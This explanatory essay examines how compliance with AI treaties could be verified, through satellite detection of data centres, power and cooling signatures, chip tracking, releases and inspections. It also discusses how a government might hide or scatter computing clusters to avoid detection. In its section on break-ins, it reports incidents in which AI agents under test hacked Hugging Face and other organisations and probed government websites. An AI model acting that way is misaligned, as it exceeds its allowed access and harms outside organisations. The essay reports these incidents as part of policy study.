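A large data centre is visible from space long before it opens. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the organisation's analysts start from company announcements, news reports and permits, then look for the site in satellite images. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings, while commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less show individual cooling fans. The time from construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). An observer who spots the cleared land therefore usually has at least a year's notice of the new computing capacity, whereas bomb debris could be detected only after a test.

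On 23 November 2026, Epoch AI updated its list of AI data centres to 99 sites, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for computing hardware. The largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which Epoch estimated at 1,246 megawatts, with computing power equal to about 1.5 million H100 chips. Less than three weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had ranked Colossus 2 second at 946 megawatts, behind Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037. SpaceXAI may have brought more chips into service in between, but the estimates are also rough. About 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, and an error of that size could reverse the order of the two sites.

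Epoch estimates that its catalogue covers about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI treaties, put the coverage of an earlier version at 15%. The missing capacity is not necessarily hidden, because the catalogue mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and covers the United States best. Sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find and could add up to a lot of capacity.

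Outsiders would have trouble repeating some of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which has a similar model, sells its results privately.

### Cooling equipment and heat

An AI data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory from above until its cooling units are installed. A rack of modern AI chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Nearly all of this power turns into heat, so builders surround the building or cover its roof with large cooling units. Analysts also look for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

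They can estimate the size of a site from the same equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing hardware, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch's analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The capacity listed in a permit was almost identical. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook another kind of cooler for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

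Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies the method to a Chinese site, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. By June 2025 one building was structurally complete, and coloured smears in the images showed that some of its fans were turning. Later the analysts also used cars parked outside a building and water vapour above the cooling towers as signs of activity. By August 2026 they estimated that Horinger had 170 megawatts of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. They did not count one of its three zones because it lacked the cooling capacity that AI chips need.

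Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought satellite images were unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Epoch's work on Horinger suggests that they were too pessimistic about the largest modern sites, although Epoch also used company disclosures and a local government announcement. Scher and Thiergart's doubts are better founded for some other designs, such as Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. There are also many ordinary sites to rule out. China alone had 633 hyperscale and large data centres in 2023, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025).

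Cooling equipment is better evidence of a data center than heat is. A thermal camera may show that a building stays at about the same temperature day and night, which suggests that its chips run constantly, but many factories could show the same pattern. Heat is even harder to detect underwater. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. They concluded that satellites would probably not detect the warming in most coastal waters, because it would be smaller than the natural variation in temperature. They thought observers were much more likely to detect the construction and maintenance work than the finished site.

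### Power draw

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 120,000 American homes use. Teague and colleagues estimate about 150 megawatts. An electricity company would almost certainly notice such a customer, but an analyst would still have to estimate how much computing that power supports. Colossus 2 has about 1.2 H100-equivalents per kilowatt, while Horinger, with its less efficient Huawei chips, has about 0.5. An analyst who assumed that Horinger used the same chips as Colossus 2 would estimate its capacity at about 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

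Smaller clusters are harder to recognise. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, which assume that each H100 draws about one kilowatt. Their data centre counts come from a 2023 survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Power draw | Typical cooling | Data centres at least this large | Ordinary sites with similar loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
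| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 | Millions of mid-size businesses |

Pilz and Heim were only 70% confident in their range for the number of sites above 10 megawatts, and they thought it was probably an undercount because they were missing Chinese and company-owned data centres. A steady load of 10 megawatts doesn't reliably identify an AI data centre, since American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. A 0.1-megawatt cluster fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and neither its power use nor its exterior distinguishes it from an ordinary business.

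Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. At that size the cooling looks out of place, because the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The evidence for the exact threshold is thin, since it comes from one test of a classifier for satellite images, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies might do better.

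Training can also produce a pattern in a data centre's power draw, because thousands of chips start, pause and save their work together. Scher and Thiergart note that while Meta was training its largest Llama 3.1 model, the data centre's power draw sometimes jumped or fell by tens of megawatts at once. Someone with access to detailed power data might recognise a training run from this pattern. But Scher and Thiergart think a developer could disguise the pattern at little cost, and the pattern would not show how well the training was going.

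### Noise and vibration

Electrical transformers hum at twice the frequency of the mains supply, which is 100 or 120 hertz depending on the country. Ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations produce energy in the same narrow band, so Teague and colleagues warn that the hum alone is not enough to identify a data centre. Cooling fans and compressors also make the ground vibrate slightly.

All of these signals require sensors near the suspected site. Koopmanschap and Barten regard the signals as a way to confirm a suspicion, mainly about underground sites that no camera can see, rather than to search a whole country. The acoustic records of Joe-1 likewise became useful only after the debris had revealed the explosion.

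### Scattered clusters

A developer can spread its chips across many sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a country that trains a model on 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each instead of one site with 100,000. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as about 5,500 American homes. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to work reliably only for sites that draw more power than that. Total power use would be about the same, but an analyst would see at most 20 unremarkable loads and have no obvious reason to connect them.

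Training a model across distant sites is difficult because the chips have to keep exchanging results, and connections between sites are slower than those inside a building. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined government could spread training out much further at an acceptable cost, though they are unsure how well the newer methods will work at large scale.

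The need for technicians also makes a project harder to keep secret. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Many common faults need a technician to clean a cable or reseat a part by hand. Twenty secret sites would need twenty teams of technicians, any of whom might talk.

As training methods improve, the single site needed to match a given model can also become too small to detect. Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3 implies about 25,000 H100-equivalents running for 49 days. If the compute needed for the same performance halves every eight months, then after about 11 months 10,000 H100-equivalents could train an equally capable model in the same time, and after about three years 1,000 could. But the power capacity of the largest known data centre has been doubling every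 ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so the biggest sites are becoming easier to detect.

These thresholds also assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government tried seriously to hide a cluster, analysts could not rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a cluster at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

### Chip shipments

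Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking the chips to searching for the buildings. Few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies' plants could in principle follow every new chip, whatever the size of the cluster it goes into.

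Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole and the remaining 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. This limit is very loose, since a million chips would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Shipping records show who received the chips but not what the owner did with them, and smuggled servers look like any other electronics.

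### What could correspond to a bomb test

An analyst could have all this evidence and still not know what a country's best model can do. The debris from Joe-1 was much more informative. It left the Soviet Union without the government's consent, it could hardly have come from anything but an atomic explosion, and it showed that the bomb had worked. A training run ends with a file of weights on storage drives, after which the chips go on to other work and the cooling continues. If the power draw falls for a while, the cause could just as well be a failed run or a repair.

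Seeing a building does not tell outsiders what anyone has trained in it, or even who uses it. Epoch AI's data on record-setting sites lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which is owned by SpaceXAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Horinger has about three times the computing power that Kimi K3's training seems to have needed. It could therefore be hosting several such training runs, or none if Huawei is using the chips to answer customers' requests.

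A developer can also make its models more capable without a larger training run, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. It can get further gains from post-training or from letting a model work longer on each answer, as DeepSeek did with R1. None of this requires a new building that a satellite could photograph.

### Releases, evaluations and break-ins

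Outsiders learn most from a public release. DeepSeek's release of R1, for example, let them see within days how close a Chinese company had come to OpenAI. If a developer publishes the weights, outsiders can test the model itself as often as they like, which is far better evidence than bomb debris. But in 1949 the Soviet government couldn't test its bomb in the open air without debris drifting abroad, whereas a developer decides whether and when to release a model and can use it privately for months. A release therefore shows only that the developer had reached a certain level by that date.

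Outside evaluators can test a model before its release, but only if the developer lets them. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties with such tests between rival governments. The evaluators must be sure that they have the right model, neither side may learn the other's secrets, and the tests must measure the abilities that matter. Nvidia's H100 chip has a secure mode that could help with the first two by running only code that both sides had approved. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could resist a determined government, and they consider the science of evaluation immature. A poor test result is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, since better instructions or tools may later reveal it.

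Several incidents in 2026 gave outsiders evidence that the developers had not planned to release. They involved AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision:

- In July, agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says that the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.
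- On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported.
- In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites, according to the Associated Press.

These accidents are the closest parallels to bomb debris, because their effects reached other organisations without anyone intending it. But each time the developer itself publicly identified its models. Hugging Face could tell that someone had broken in, but a break-in has no equivalent of the isotopes that chemists used to identify plutonium. Great speed or scale might suggest that AI was involved without showing whose it was, and human hackers can use AI too. A government with a secret programme would have little reason to come forward as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Such an accident also may not happen when a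 new model reaches an important level of ability, and if it does, it is evidence mainly of skill at breaking into computers.

### Inspections and measuring devices

Supporters of an AI treaty have a good reply to much of this. If governments agreed to let inspectors and measuring devices into their data centres, the inspectors would not have to infer what was happening from the cooling fans. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

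- security features built into the chips;
- devices that read the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, the chips' power use;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

They treat satellite images only as a less robust supplement. They combine several methods because a government would have to defeat all of them to hide a violation.

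Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. The developer would keep copies of the weights from different stages, together with the data and settings. Inspectors would load one copy in a data centre that both sides trusted, repeat a short stretch of training and check whether the result matched the next copy. They would then add up the verified work and compare it with what the site's chips could have done in the same period. If the unaccounted-for computing capacity was too small for a forbidden run, the site would pass.

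Inspectors have little margin for error. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could not account for 5% of them, the gap would be 3.6 million chip-hours, more than the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3. Honest operators could easily create a gap of this size, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run declared as 10²⁵ calculations actually takes 1.5 × 10²⁵.

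Scher and Thiergart also estimated how long each measure would take to design and put into use:

| Measure | Time needed, estimated in 2024 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visiting data centres and counting chips | Could start immediately | Governments must grant access |
| Limits on data flow between small groups of chips, so that they can answer requests but not train a large model together | 1–2 years | Better methods for scattered training could defeat the limits |
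| Remote location checks, based on how quickly a chip answers a signal | 2–4 years | Someone could extract the chip's secret key and fake its location |
| Repeating parts of a training run | 1–5 years | Both sides must trust the data centre that repeats it |
| Tamper-resistant monitoring devices attached to chips | 2–5 years | Nobody has yet designed and proved a secure version |

They called their assumptions very optimistic and had little confidence in most of the figures. Their time estimates assumed political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they wrote that the vast majority of the measures needed years of research before anyone could use them. Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion a year later. They thought that whistleblower programmes and interviews would need little preparation, but that governments could probably get round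 the chip features and sensors until researchers had made substantial progress.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about known sites. They consider continuous monitoring technically sufficient because inspectors who were still unsure could shut a site down by cutting its power. Baker and colleagues are less confident partly because they want inspectors to verify a working data centre without learning its owner's secrets, which is much harder than checking that it is switched off.

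Even reliable inspections would cover only the sites that inspectors knew about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models need less compute. One of the treaty proposals they compare, by Scher and colleagues, would require monitoring clusters of about 16 or more H100s. The smallest such cluster would draw about 20 kilowatts, several hundred times less than the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect. Inspectors would have to find it by tracking chips or through someone who knew about it.

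A treaty would also need rules that make AI models safer. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might prove a developer had stayed under a compute limit without showing that the limit kept its models safe. Inspectors would have to test the models to judge that.
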